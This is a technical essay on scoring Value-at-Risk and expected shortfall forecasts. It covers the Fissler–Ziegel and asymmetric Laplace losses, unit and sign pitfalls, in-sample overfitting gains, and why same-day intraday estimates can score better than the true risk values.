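Taylor (2019) arrived at a joint loss through the asymmetric Laplace distribution, whose negative log-likelihood contains the pinball loss. Linking the scale of that distribution to ES gives

AL(q, e, y) = pinball loss/(α(−e)) + log(−e) − log(1 − α).

An analyst can use this loss without believing that returns follow an asymmetric Laplace distribution, but using it does involve assuming that their mean is zero. Multiplying out the pinball loss shows that AL equals FZ0 plus a constant plus y/(−e). The last term combines the return with the forecast, so it does not fit the Fissler–Ziegel form. Its expected value is zero when the mean return is zero. Otherwise the expected loss is lowest when the ES forecast equals the true ES minus the mean.

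For daily returns the effect is small. With a mean of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 1%, the true 5% ES of a normal return is −2.01%, and AL favours −2.06%. For annual returns with a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 16%, the true ES is −27% and AL favours −33%. In *Modeling Joint Tail Risk and Dependence for Cryptocurrencies*, Chen, Koike and Lin (2026) state the zero-mean condition for the AL loss they use to fit models of Bitcoin and Ethereum returns.

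*Quantile-based modeling of scale dynamics in financial returns* (2026) adjusts for the mean by replacing e with e − μ, where μ is the model's own forecast of the mean and must lie above its ES forecast. The minimum is then in the right place if μ is correct. But the loss depends on the ES and mean forecasts only through the gap between them. A model whose ES and mean forecasts are both too high by the same amount therefore gets the same loss on every return as a model with the same VaR forecast and correct ES and mean forecasts.

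"AL" also refers to more than one formula. Taylor and Wang (2025), in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, define it as the Fissler–Ziegel loss with G₁ = 0 and G₂(e) = −1/e, which leaves out the term y/(−e). This version equals FZ0 plus a constant and needs no assumption about the mean. They write that H must be strictly concave, but the theorem requires it to be strictly convex, as it is for this loss. *A dynamic factor semiparametric model for VaR and expected shortfall* (2026) uses "AL" for a loss attributed to Acerbi and Székely.

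### Forecasts that are positive or in the wrong order

FZ0 and AL both need a negative ES forecast. Forecasts for daily returns at low probability levels rarely violate this, but an implementation still has to handle the exceptions. *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (2025) excludes ES forecasts at or above −10⁻¹² from its FZ0 calculation. If only one model has such a forecast, the analyst should drop that day for all models so that the averages cover the same days.

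Patton and colleagues also require e ≤ q. An ES forecast above the VaR forecast is incoherent, but FZ0 can still be computed for it as long as e is negative. The two-step proof does not use the condition e ≤ q, and the best e for a given q never lies above q.

Other members of the class work for forecasts of any sign. The 2015 note by Fissler and colleagues suggests G₁(q) = q with G₂(e) = exp(e), and its simulations use the logistic version G₂(e) = exp(e)/(1 + exp(e)). Both choices of G₂ are positive and increasing for every e. Du and colleagues use the logistic loss for GDP growth in the G7 economies, where even the 10% ES could be positive. With this loss, they could also score forecasts that wrongly put ES above VaR without altering them. Their simplest model, which predicts ES from past growth alone, produced such forecasts in 28 of 70 quarters for Italy.

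The drawback of the logistic loss is that its rankings can depend on the unit of returns. Suppose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%. If the analyst measures them in percent, a VaR forecast of −1.80 instead of −1.645 raises the expected loss roughly three times as much as an error of the same size in ES. If the analyst enters the same returns as decimals, the VaR error raises it about 400 times as much, and the loss barely responds to ES. Du and colleagues therefore fix the scale at one percentage point for all countries and models.

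FZ0 does not have this problem. Multiplying all returns and forecasts by c adds log c to every loss, which cancels when forecasts are compared. Patton and colleagues prove that, when VaR and ES are both negative, FZ0 is the only member of the class with this property, apart from versions of it shifted or rescaled by a constant. They also cite Nolde and Ziegel's result that no member has it in general if ES can take any sign. Sasaki and Omori (2026) mention the same property in *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models*, where they use FZ0 to compare forecasts for IBM's stock.

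Copying a formula from a paper with the opposite sign convention can also cause errors. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) writes the logistic loss with G₂(x) = −exp(−x)/(1 + exp(−x)), which is correct when falls in value are counted as positive. With returns in their usual sign, this G₂ is negative, and in the running example it would give the true VaR the highest expected loss instead of the lowest.

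### Additive constants and units

Papers add different constants to these losses, so the published losses for the same forecasts can be very different. The table gives the expected loss of the true VaR and ES for standard normal returns at 5%. The square-root loss comes from Nolde and Ziegel (2017).

| Loss | G₁(q) | G₂(e) | ES forecast must be | Expected loss of the true pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
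| FZ0 | 0 | −1/e | negative | 0.724 |
| AL | 0 | −1/e | negative | 1.775 |
| Square-root | 0 | 1/(2√(−e)) | negative | 1.436 |
| Logistic, as in Chen and colleagues | q | exp(e)/(1 + exp(e)) | any real number | 0.677 |
| Logistic, as in Du and colleagues | q | exp(e)/(1 + exp(e)) | any real number | −0.017 |

FZ0 and AL differ here by 1 − log(0.95), or 1.051. The two logistic versions differ by log 2, which Chen and colleagues add and Du and colleagues leave out. If the returns in this example are percentages, converting them to decimals lowers the expected FZ0 loss from 0.724 to −3.881, so a negative average is normal for FZ0.

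None of this changes the difference between two forecasts' FZ0 losses, but it does change that difference as a percentage of the loss. In the running example, the true pair's loss is 0.015 lower than the t forecast's under both FZ0 and AL, which is 2.1% of the t forecast's FZ0 loss but 0.9% of its AL loss. If returns are in decimals, the average FZ0 loss is negative and the percentage loses its usual meaning.

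Taylor and Wang report percentage improvements over a simple benchmark, the historical distribution of the last 250 days. The average of their 90 forecasting methods improves on it by 16.0% under the pinball loss and 10.2% under AL. The AL figure depends on the added constant and on measuring returns in percent, whereas the pinball figure would be the same in any unit. The two percentages therefore do not show that the gain was larger for VaR than for VaR and ES together.

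## When the estimate was fitted to the data it is scored on

If the true values are among the candidates, an estimate chosen to minimise average loss cannot have a higher average loss than the true values on the same days. It will almost always have a lower one.

Suppose ten returns drawn from a standard normal distribution are 1.7, 1.1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2, −0.5, −0.8 and −1.3. Their 5% quantile is the lowest return, −1.3, because each return makes up 10% of the list. The table compares this estimate with the true VaR of −1.645, then repeats the comparison with the lowest return changed to −2.4.

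| Lowest return | Sample quantile | Its average pinball loss | Average loss of the truth | Expected loss of the sample quantile on new days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.3 | −1.3 | 0.075 | 0.092 | 0.111 |
| −2.4 | −2.4 | 0.124 | 0.162 | 0.123 |

In sample, the sample quantile has a lower loss than the true value whether the worst day was mild or severe, because it moves with that day. On new days, the true value has an expected loss of 0.103, lower than that of either estimate.

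The value −1.3 is the true 5% quantile of a different distribution, which gives each of the ten returns a probability of one tenth. Average loss on the list is expected loss under that distribution, so −1.3 minimises it for any consistent loss. Likewise, among constant forecasts, the sample VaR and ES together minimise the average of every joint loss in the Fissler–Ziegel class that can score them. An analyst who reads both numbers off a year of returns has therefore minimised FZ0 over that year without running an optimiser.

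### The size of the gain for one quantile

Let q be the true VaR, f the density of returns at q, and g the share of the observed returns at or below q, minus α. For a forecast x close to q, the average loss of x minus that of q is approximately

g(x − q) + f(x − q)²/2.

The first term comes from sampling error, because the observed share of exceedances is rarely exactly α. The second is the curvature of the expected loss. The sum is lowest at x = q − g/f, where it equals −g²/(2f). With n independent days, g has mean zero and variance α(1 − α)/n, so

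expected in-sample gain = α(1 − α)/(2nf).

On new days, the excess loss of the fitted x is f(x − q)²/2. Substituting x − q = −g/f gives g²/(2f) again. To this approximation, the gain on the old data therefore equals the excess loss on new data in every sample, not just on average. An estimate that beats the true value by a wide margin on the old data does so because it is far from the true value. Hansen (2010), in *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, derives the joint distribution of the two quantities in large samples for general fitting criteria.

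For standard normal returns at the 5% level, the formula gives a gain of 0.0475/(2 × 0.1031 × n), or 0.230/n. With 250 days, that is 0.00092, about 0.9% of the true value's expected loss. At the 1% level, the gain is 0.186/n, which is smaller in absolute terms but about 2.8% of the expected loss with 250 days.

These figures use a large-sample approximation, which may be inaccurate when 250 days contain only two or three exceedances. For returns spread evenly over an interval, the exact gain can be calculated from the average positions of the ordered returns. With 250 days, the exact gain is larger than the formula's result by 2% at the 5% level and 10% at the 1% level, so the approximation is good enough for judging orders of magnitude.

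Over 2,500 days, roughly the ten years in the simulation by Gatta and colleagues, fitting a single constant would gain only 0.09%. The 10% gap they found is more than a hundred times as large because they built each estimate from prices on the day being scored.

### Several parameters and the joint loss

The argument carries over to any number of parameters. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss at the true parameters, and let V be the covariance matrix of one day's loss gradient there. For one quantile, H is f and V is α(1 − α). In general,

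expected in-sample gain = tr(H⁻¹V)/(2n),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The expected excess loss on new data is again the same amount. Days need not be independent for this. If the model is correct, nobody can predict the gradient at the true parameters from past information, so the daily gradients are uncorrelated.

Patton and colleagues derive both matrices for models fitted by minimising FZ0. For two constants, a VaR of q and an ES of e, their formulas reduce to

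tr(H⁻¹V) = (1 − α)/(f(−e)) + Var[(q − Y)⁺]/(α²e²).

For standard normal returns at 5%, the two terms are 4.47 and 1.43. *Estimation and Inference for the Joint Autoregressive Quantile-Expected Shortfall Model* (Cai, Tan and He, 2026) splits the variance in the second term into the variance of returns within the tail and the squared distance between VaR and ES, and its formula also gives 1.43 for the term. The expected gain is half the sum of the two terms, 5.89, divided by n, or 2.95/n. About three quarters of the gain comes from fitting the VaR.

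The next table gives the gain for 250 days. Its last column converts the FZ0 gain into the equivalent error in ES, using the rule that an ES forecast wrong by a proportion r raises the expected loss by about r²/2.

| Level α | Pinball gain, as a share of the loss | FZ0 gain | ES error with the same expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 0.012 | about 15% |
| 2.5% | 1.4% | 0.018 | about 19% |
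| 1% | 2.8% | 0.034 | about 26% |

At 5%, the fitted pair would have the same expected loss on new days as a forecast with the exact VaR and an ES 15% off. Yet it would appear to beat the true values on the year used to fit it. This apparent gain is close to the 0.015 that separated the normal and t forecasts in the previous section, so one year of in-sample losses can hide an important difference between models.

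Fat tails make the gain larger because the sample ES then depends heavily on a few extreme days. For a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the gain is about 5.6/n at the 5% level, nearly twice that for a normal distribution.

The general formula dates from Takeuchi's 1976 work on likelihoods. *Information-Corrected Estimation* (2018) splits the gap between performance on old and new data into three parts: the fitted model's gain over the true parameters on the old data, the chance deviation of the true parameters' performance on those data from its expected value, and the fitted model's excess loss on new data. The second part averages zero and the other two average tr(H⁻¹V)/(2n) each, so the gap averages tr(H⁻¹V)/n.

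### Maximum likelihood also beats the truth on average

Many VaR models are fitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed returns most probable, without using the pinball loss or FZ0. Such a fit can therefore have a higher average loss than the true values in a given sample, but if the model is correctly specified, its loss is still lower on average across samples.

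The reason is a link between the loss and the likelihood. A consistent loss has an expected gradient of zero at the true parameters, whatever those parameters are. Differentiating that statement with respect to the parameters shows that the covariance between the loss gradient and the gradient of the log-likelihood is −H. Maximum likelihood estimates deviate from the true parameters by I⁻¹ times the average log-likelihood gradient, where I is the Fisher information, the variance of that gradient on one day. The sampling-error term in the average loss therefore has expectation −tr(HI⁻¹)/n, and the curvature term has expectation +tr(HI⁻¹)/(2n). That leaves

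expected in-sample gain = tr(HI⁻¹)/(2n).

This is never larger than tr(H⁻¹V)/(2n), because in large samples no regular estimator has a smaller variance than maximum likelihood. The excess loss of maximum likelihood on new data is also tr(HI⁻¹)/(2n), so the method with the smaller advantage on the old data does better on new data.

Suppose an analyst fits the mean and standard deviation of normal returns by maximum likelihood and computes the 5% VaR and ES from them. The expected gain over the true values is 0.121/n under the pinball loss and 1.54/n under FZ0, both about half the gain of the sample VaR and ES. By the same large-sample approximation, the maximum likelihood VaR has a lower average pinball loss than the true VaR in about 65% of samples, compared with essentially 100% for the sample quantile.

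A simulation by Patton and colleagues confirms that the less accurate method can have the lower in-sample loss. They generated 2,500 or 5,000 days from a GARCH model, in which today's volatility depends on yesterday's volatility and return, and estimated it in several ways. Minimising FZ0 gives the lowest average FZ0 loss on the fitted data by construction. But when the shocks were normal, the resulting VaR and ES estimates had mean absolute errors about 30% larger than those from maximum likelihood. With skewed, fat-tailed shocks, for which the normal likelihood was wrong, the errors were still about 16% larger. Minimising the pinball loss gave errors 40% and 24% larger than maximum likelihood for the normal and skewed shocks respectively.

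Narayan, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *Expected Pinball Loss for Quantile Regression and Inverse CDF Estimation* that a model trained on the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels can estimate a single quantile more efficiently than one trained on that quantile's loss alone.

### When a fitted estimate need not win

The guarantee does not hold if the candidates do not include the truth. In the earlier example with the varying mean, the informed forecaster's VaR has an expected pinball loss of 0.103, and the best constant has 0.146. Fitting the constant to 250 days lowers its loss on those days by 0.0013 on average, far less than the difference of 0.043.

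A slightly wrong model class can still beat the truth in-sample when the sample is short. Suppose its best member has an expected FZ0 loss 0.005 above the truth's, which corresponds to an ES forecast about 10% off, and suppose fitting lowers the average in-sample loss by 2.95/n over n days. The fitted model's average loss is then expected to be lower than the truth's for samples of up to about 590 days, and higher for longer ones. A truth that ranks low on a short sample and high on a long one fits this pattern.

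The guarantee also fails if the fitting criterion differs from the scoring loss, as it does under maximum likelihood. It also differs in the method of Cai and colleagues, who first fit a VaR model by the pinball loss and then an ES model by least squares, partly because the joint loss is hard to minimise numerically. These two steps give the same estimates as minimising FZ0 when the forecasts are constant, but generally not when they change daily, so the true values could then have the lower average FZ0 loss. The same can happen if a numerical search stops short of the minimum. If a model fitted by FZ0 could have produced the true values but has a higher average FZ0 loss than they do on the same data, the optimiser has failed to find the minimum.

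### Fitted quantiles have too many exceedances on new days

When a quantile regression with an intercept is fitted, the share of exceedances in the same data is almost exactly α, because otherwise shifting the intercept would lower the average loss. On new data the share tends to be higher. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a linear model with normally distributed predictors, even when the model is correct and there are many more observations than parameters. With d predictors and n observations, a fitted quantile at level τ above one half covers about τ − (τ − ½)d/n of new outcomes. With ten observations per predictor, a 90% quantile covers only about 86%.

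By symmetry, a VaR fitted with d predictors to n days of data has an exceedance rate of about α + (½ − α)d/n on new days. With five predictors and 250 days, a nominal 5% rate becomes about 5.9%.

The bias comes mainly from errors in the slopes, which put the forecast too high on some days and too low on others. In the lower tail, returns become denser towards the centre of the distribution, so a VaR forecast that is too high adds more exceedances than a forecast that is too low by the same amount removes. An error in the intercept can raise or lower the share of exceedances, depending on the distribution.

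The formula matched Bai and colleagues' simulations closely when d/n was small, but their real data showed less undercoverage than it predicts. On a survey of medical spending with d/n of 0.1, a linear model of the 90% quantile covered 88.7% of new cases, while the formula predicts 86%. Replacing the outcomes with ones simulated from a linear model gave 88.9%, so misspecification does not seem to explain the difference. Flexible models did much worse, with a neural network with 512-unit layers covering between 63% and 88% across six datasets.

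In *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) found a visible bias with 15 to 30 predictors and 300 observations, and more than twice the intended 10% error rate with 90 predictors. They correct it by changing the level used in the fit or by adding a constant to the forecasts, and they choose the correction by leaving out each observation in turn. A shortcut finds the coverage results for all the left-out observations with about as much computation as one regression. Changing the level was enough when the ratio of predictors to observations (d/n) was at most about 0.1. Above that, they also had to shrink the slopes towards zero.

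The adjusted level can also be calculated from a formula, but the one attributed to Bai and colleagues, (τ − d/(2n))/(1 − d/(2n)), would make the coverage worse. At 90% with d/n of 0.1, it gives 89.5%. Solving Bai and colleagues' approximation for the level gives a denominator of 1 − d/n instead, and an adjusted level of 94.4%. For VaR the formula becomes (α − d/(2n))/(1 − d/n), so the regression with five predictors and 250 days needs a level of 4.1% to get exceedances on 5% of new days.

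### Penalties and cross-validation

The expected gap in loss between old and new data is tr(H⁻¹V)/n, so adding that amount to a fitted model's average loss gives an approximately unbiased estimate of its loss on new days. When the likelihood is correctly specified, H equals V and the trace is the number of parameters. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) covers this case, and *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (2019) presents Takeuchi's criterion as the extension to misspecified models. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) interprets the trace as an effective number of parameters.

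For FZ0, a penalty based on the number of parameters is far too small. Two constants fitted to normal returns have an effective parameter count of 5.9 at the 5% level and 16.9 at the 1% level. With 250 days at the 5% level, the right penalty is 0.024, but counting two parameters would give 0.008.

Even with the correct penalty, the fitted estimate sometimes scores better than the true value. For a single quantile, this happens in about 16% of samples.

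The penalty is also hard to estimate, because H contains the density of returns at the VaR. Patton and colleagues estimate that density by counting returns within a narrow band around the VaR forecast. In their simulations, 95% confidence intervals based on the estimated matrices had coverage of about 88% to 96% at levels of 5% and above. Coverage tended to be too low at 2.5% and 1%, particularly with 2,500 days of data instead of 5,000. A penalty estimated from 250 days at 1% would be a rough guide at best.

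Cross-validation avoids estimating H and V. The analyst leaves out part of the data, fits the model to the rest, scores it on the part left out, and repeats this until every day has been left out once. In the first list of ten returns, leaving out any day except the worst gives the same estimate of −1.3. Leaving out the worst day gives −0.8, and the pinball loss for that day's return of −1.3 is 0.475. The average loss over all ten days rises from 0.075 to 0.122, above the true value's average of 0.092. With real returns it is safer to leave out blocks of consecutive days, because the days around a volatile day contain a good deal of information about it.

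Resampling the data is another option. Efron called the gap between a model's error on new data and its error on the data it was fitted to "optimism", and *Excess Optimism* (2016) sets out his theorem for general losses. An exactly unbiased estimate of optimism is hard to derive for such losses, but the bootstrap provides an approximate one by refitting the model to many artificial datasets.

### The case for comparing models on the full sample

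In-sample evidence can still be useful. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, defend it for testing whether a variable such as the dividend–price ratio helps to predict returns at all. They compare regressions with and without the variable. An F-test does this on the full sample, and its critical value allows for the better fit that an irrelevant variable produces. With suitable critical values, in-sample and out-of-sample tests are equally reliable when there is no predictability. When there is some, the in-sample test is often more likely to detect it because it uses all the data. Searching through many variables and reporting the best one invalidates both kinds of test, since a researcher can repeat an out-of-sample exercise as often as an in-sample one.

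The journal version of *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* concludes that in-sample results will typically be more credible than out-of-sample results. It mentions one exception, in which a variable's effect reverses exactly halfway through the sample and cancels out overall, but treats this as a curiosity.

Diebold, who helped create the standard test for comparing forecasts, made a similar argument in 2015. He asked why anyone would compare models by recreating the forecasts they would have made in the past, when such exercises "waste data by splitting samples". *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* supports this argument for regression models by showing that these comparisons amount to tests of simple hypotheses about parameters, which conventional tests could check with more power. In a 2017 blog post, *on inefficiency of pseudo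 out of sample*, Diebold welcomed work by Hirano and Wright that identifies where the inefficiency comes from and finds that bagging, which averages results over many resampled datasets, can remove much of it.

In *Comment*, a reply to Diebold, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) accept that out-of-sample comparisons are weak tests of whether a parameter is zero, but argue that they are harder to manipulate than in-sample ones. In their simulation, no predictor has any effect, and a researcher uses 50 observations to compare regressions on four predictors with the true model. A single regression chosen in advance has a 5% chance of reducing the in-sample sum of squared errors by 9.49 or more. If the researcher picks the best of all four-predictor regressions from a pool of 25 predictors, the chance exceeds 70%. Out-of-sample, the chance reaches 5% only with a pool of 20 predictors, or 4,845 regressions.

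This protection weakens if the analyst compensates for larger models' estimation error, and searching for a favourable date to split the data can more than quadruple the rate of false findings. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results, partly because a good out-of-sample result is more likely to be spurious if the same model fits poorly in-sample.

The full-sample case carries over directly to VaR. For a single quantile, the in-sample gain exceeds 3.84 times its mean in only 5% of samples. With 250 normal returns at the 5% level, a fitted constant must therefore beat a stated VaR by more than about 3.4% of the loss before the gap is evidence against the stated value. Inoue and Kilian's results require a calculated threshold like this one and cover only pairs of models in which one contains the other, so they do not justify ranking a GARCH model and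 a quantile regression by their raw in-sample losses.

Even when one model nests another, the raw in-sample ranking can be misleading. Patton and colleagues fitted two models of VaR and ES to the S&P 500, one in which a single variable drives both measures and a larger one that lets them move separately. Because the larger model contains the smaller, its average in-sample FZ0 loss could not be higher, and it was slightly lower. But over the following 17 years, the smaller model had the lower average loss.

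## When the estimate has already seen the outcome

An estimate computed from a single day's prices is far more closely tied to that day's return than a constant fitted to ten years of returns is. In the simulation by Gatta and colleagues, many such estimates have a lower average loss than the true values, even when they are far from those values.

### The simulated series and the estimates

Gatta and colleagues measure each day's risk after the market closes, using that day's price movements. Analysts already do this for volatility by adding up squared intraday returns. There are two methods to compare for VaR and ES.

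The older method, called DH after Dimitriadis and Halbleib, takes the quantile and tail mean of the day's intraday returns and multiplies both by √c, where c is the number of returns. With 39 returns, the multiplier is 6.2. This scaling is correct if price changes over long and short periods have the same distribution apart from their size, a property called self-similarity. *How informative is high-frequency data for tail risk estimation and forecasting?* proposes the method for returns sampled on a clock that runs faster when the market is more active.

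Their own, newer method fits a Student's t distribution to the intraday returns, derives the distribution of the sum of c such returns, and calculates VaR and ES from that distribution. It fixes the mean at zero. Some variants replace the zero with a weighted average of past daily returns over a window of 5 or 21 days. Others first filter the intraday returns to account for correlation between neighbouring ones.

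To test these methods, Gatta and colleagues generated twelve series of ten years each. Each day has 39, 78 or 130 intraday returns, drawn from a normal or a Student's t distribution, with or without slight autocorrelation. The parameters are typical values from eight US bank stocks and stay constant within each series, so the true VaR and ES are the same every day. An exact formula gives these true values for normal returns, but for t returns they are themselves estimated by Monte Carlo simulation. The published figures appear to average the series with and without autocorrelation.

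The table gives results for normal returns at the 5% level with 39 intraday returns. Distance is the root mean squared error relative to the true values. Distances and pinball losses are in thousandths.

| Estimate | VaR distance | Pinball loss | ES distance | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 1.276 | 0 | 0.939 |
| DH | 4.005 | 1.146 | 4.99 | 0.815 |
| t-based | 2.544 | 1.269 | 3.19 | 0.930 |
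| t-based, filter | 2.876 | 1.238 | 3.65 | 0.897 |
| t-based, 21-day mean | 3.629 | 1.290 | 4.12 | 0.947 |
| t-based, filter, 21-day mean | 3.865 | 1.259 | 4.48 | 0.913 |
| t-based, 5-day mean | 6.034 | 1.372 | 6.34 | 1.052 |
| t-based, filter, 5-day mean | 6.183 | 1.341 | 6.59 | 1.013 |

DH has the lowest loss on both measures, although its VaR estimate is more than 1.5 times as far from the true value as that of the plain t-based method. The filter has a similar but smaller effect. In all 27 comparisons on normal returns (three levels, three values of c and three treatments of the mean), adding the filter moves the VaR estimate further from the true value but lowers its pinball loss.

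The joint loss is FZ0, computed with returns in percent. The formula printed in the paper leaves out the final −1, but the reported values include it. The truth's pinball loss of 1.276 thousandths implies an ES of about −2.55%, so the true VaR and ES have an expected FZ0 of log 2.55, or 0.94. DH's advantage over the truth, 0.124, is large on this scale, since a forecaster with the correct VaR would have to understate ES by 37% to score worse than the truth by the same amount.

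The next table gives the truth's rank among eight entries (the truth and the seven estimates) under the pinball loss. The three numbers in each cell are the ranks with 39, 78 and 130 intraday returns.

| Level | Normal returns | Student's t returns |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5, 4, 3 | 6, 6, 5 |
| 2.5% | 5, 5, 3 | 8, 6, 6 |
| 1% | 7, 6, 4 | 8, 8, 6 |

The true values never rank first or second. They rank highest when there are many intraday returns and the tails are thin, and they rank last in three cells, all with fat tails. Under the joint loss, which the paper reports at 5% and 2.5%, they again rank between third and last. DH has the lowest loss in 28 of the 30 cells across the two losses.

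### Why the loss rewards closeness to the return

Gatta and colleagues attribute the result to the information available at the close, when an analyst who has the data for the estimate also has the day's return. The return is then no longer uncertain, and the VaR with the lowest pinball loss is the return itself, with a loss of zero. The loss therefore favours estimates that lie close to the return, though they are meant to describe the risk. Gatta and colleagues conclude that such losses give incoherent results for same-day estimates, and they rely instead on the distance from the truth, calibration tests and next-day forecasts.

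This argument shows why the true values need not rank first. It does not yet explain how using the return improves the estimates' scores when none of them is designed to predict it, or why DH's score improves so much more than the others do. The calculations below are illustrations for standard normal daily returns and do not come from the paper.

The most extreme case occurs when the analyst estimates the mean of the intraday returns from the same day and scales it up, which gives exactly the day's return. With a known standard deviation of 1, the VaR estimate is then the return minus 1.645. Its pinball loss is 0.05 × 1.645, or 0.082, every day, which is 20% below the true VaR's expected loss of 0.103. Yet this estimate is typically a standard deviation away from the true VaR, and no return falls below it. Gatta and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the mean to zero or taking it from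 earlier days.

An estimate can also score better because it uses part of the day's return. Suppose the morning and the afternoon each contribute half of the day's variance, and an analyst computes the VaR of the whole day's return at midday. The correct answer is the morning return minus 1.645 × 0.707. Only the afternoon return is still uncertain, so the expected loss falls in proportion to the standard deviation, from 0.103 to 0.073. The midday VaR typically lies 0.86 standard deviations from the correct opening value. In general, if the known part of the return accounts for a share k of the day's variance, the expected loss is multiplied by √(1 − k). By this measure, DH's 10% advantage is equivalent to knowing the part of the return that accounts for about a fifth of the day's variance.

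### How much of the return each method contains

The DH estimate includes part of the day's return because DH does not subtract the average from the intraday returns. Each of the c intraday returns equals the day's return divided by c, plus a deviation from the day's average. If the day's return is x lower and the deviations are unchanged, every intraday return is x/c lower, and so is their quantile. DH multiplies this quantile by √c, so the VaR estimate is x/√c lower. The estimate therefore includes 16% of the day's return when c is 39, 11% when c is 78 and 9% when c is 130.

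The pinball loss depends only on the gap between estimate and return. If the estimate contains 16% of the return, the loss is therefore the same as if the rest of the estimate were scored against a return 16% smaller. If the rest were a perfect estimate for that smaller return, the expected loss would be 16% lower. Part of this reduction is lost because the intraday quantile has sampling noise and the rest of the estimate is slightly too cautious for the smaller return. If we treat the noise as normal, the net reduction is about 9% with 39 intraday returns.

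An estimate based on the day's variance contains much less information about the outcome. For c intraday returns with mean zero, the natural variance estimate is the sum of their squares, which equals the square of the day's return divided by c, plus a part that is independent of the day's return. A large move in either direction therefore makes the estimated risk slightly larger. This link to the outcome lowers the expected pinball loss by about z²/(2c) as a share of the true value's loss, where z is the standard normal quantile, and the noise in the variance estimate raises it by z²/(4c). The net reduction is z²/(4c), or 1.7% with 39 returns at the 5% level. If the analyst scored the same estimate against another day's return, only the noise would matter, and the estimate's expected loss would be 1.7% higher than the true value's.

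The table shows both mechanisms for 39 returns on three days. It uses the typical estimate for a day with the given return and leaves out the noise around that estimate.

| Day's return | Loss of the truth (−1.645) | Variance-based VaR | Its loss | DH VaR | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 1.287 | −1.806 | 1.134 | −2.125 | 0.831 |
| 0.5 | 0.107 | −1.629 | 0.106 | −1.565 | 0.103 |
| 3.0 | 0.232 | −1.806 | 0.240 | −1.165 | 0.208 |

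A large gain raises the variance estimate just as a large fall does, so the estimate is too cautious on the day of the gain. This adds little to the score, because on a day without an exceedance the pinball loss is only 5% of the distance between the return and the VaR. DH moves in the right direction on all three days.

These calculations agree reasonably well with the simulation. The next table gives the difference from the true VaR's average pinball loss for normal returns at the 5% level.

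| Intraday returns | Variance estimate, calculated | t-based, simulated | DH, calculated | DH, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | −1.7% | −0.5% | −9.3% | −10.2% |
| 78 | −0.9% | −0.4% | −7.8% | −7.2% |
| 130 | −0.5% | +0.4% | −6.6% | −5.9% |

Over ten years, chance can move the simulated percentages by roughly one point. DH's advantage is far too large to be chance, and a simple account of how it incorporates the day's return explains nearly all of it. The figures for the t-based method are small enough that they could be noise, so they are compatible with the formula but do little to confirm it. This method can be expected to fall somewhat short because it also has to estimate the thickness of the tails. With 39 returns, its distance from the truth is 2.5 thousandths, compared with 2.3 for a pure variance estimate.

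The same reasoning explains the odd effect of the filter. The square of the day's return is the sum of the squared intraday returns plus twice the products of all pairs of them. The unfiltered estimate uses only the squares. The filter estimates the correlation between neighbouring returns, so it also uses their products. This gives the estimate more information about the size of the day's move, but also adds noise. With 39 normal returns, the filtered estimate has a loss 3.0% below that of the true values, yet it is further from them than the unfiltered estimate is.

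Noise raises the expected loss when it is independent of today's return. The variants with a 5-day mean add an error that comes entirely from earlier days, which in this simulation carry no information about that return. The 5-day weighted average has a fifth of the variance of one day's return, and an independent error of that size should raise the expected loss by about 11%. In the simulation it raised the loss of the t-based method by 8%, 10% and 11% for the three values of c. An estimate with an error of 6.0 thousandths from earlier days therefore has a much higher loss than the true values, while DH, with an error of 4.0 thousandths from the same day, has a much lower one.

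### Fat tails and single crashes

With Student's t returns, the gaps are much larger. At the 1% level with 39 intraday returns, DH has a pinball loss of 0.476 thousandths, while the true VaR has a loss of 1.114. Yet DH's VaR is typically wrong by 55.9 thousandths, or 5.6 percentage points, about as much as the VaR itself. The t-based method has a smaller error, 22.0 thousandths, but a higher loss, 0.912.

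The intraday returns in these series have between two and four degrees of freedom, so a single large move can account for most of the fall on a bad day. Suppose one of 39 intraday returns is −10%, the others add up to zero, and the true 1% VaR is −6%. The day's return is −10%, and the true VaR has a loss of 0.99 × 4%, or 39.6 thousandths. The lowest of 39 returns makes up 2.6% of the list, so it is the 1% quantile. Multiplying it by 6.2 gives a DH estimate of about −62%. This is an absurd estimate of the stock's risk, but it avoids an exceedance, so its loss is only 0.01 × 52%, or 5.2 thousandths.

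DH therefore gains most on the days that contribute most to the true values' average loss, and those days also account for much of its very large distance from the true values. The effect depends on the lowest return setting the quantile. With 78 returns, the lowest makes up 1.3% of the list and still sets the quantile, and DH's loss is 55% below that of the true values. With 130 returns, it makes up only 0.8%, so the estimate can miss a single crash, and the advantage shrinks to 17%. At the 5% level with 130 returns, DH's loss is slightly higher than that of the true values, at 3.085 compared with 3.034.

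### FZ0 when the outcome is known

On days with a negative return, the joint loss is also lowest at the observed return. Gatta and colleagues extend their argument to this loss but don't limit the claim to such days. If the return is −2, reporting −2 for both VaR and ES gives an FZ0 loss of log 2, or 0.693, and no other pair gives a lower one. The true normal pair has a loss of 3.96 on that day.

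If the return is positive, FZ0 has no minimum. The return itself is not a permitted ES forecast, because FZ0 requires ES forecasts to be negative. When VaR and ES are both set to the same negative number e, FZ0 reduces to log(−e), which falls without limit as e approaches zero from below.

| VaR and ES estimate | FZ0 on a day with a return of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| True normal pair (−1.645, −2.063) | 0.521 |
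| −1 and −1 | 0 |
| −0.1 and −0.1 | −2.30 |
| −0.01 and −0.01 | −4.61 |

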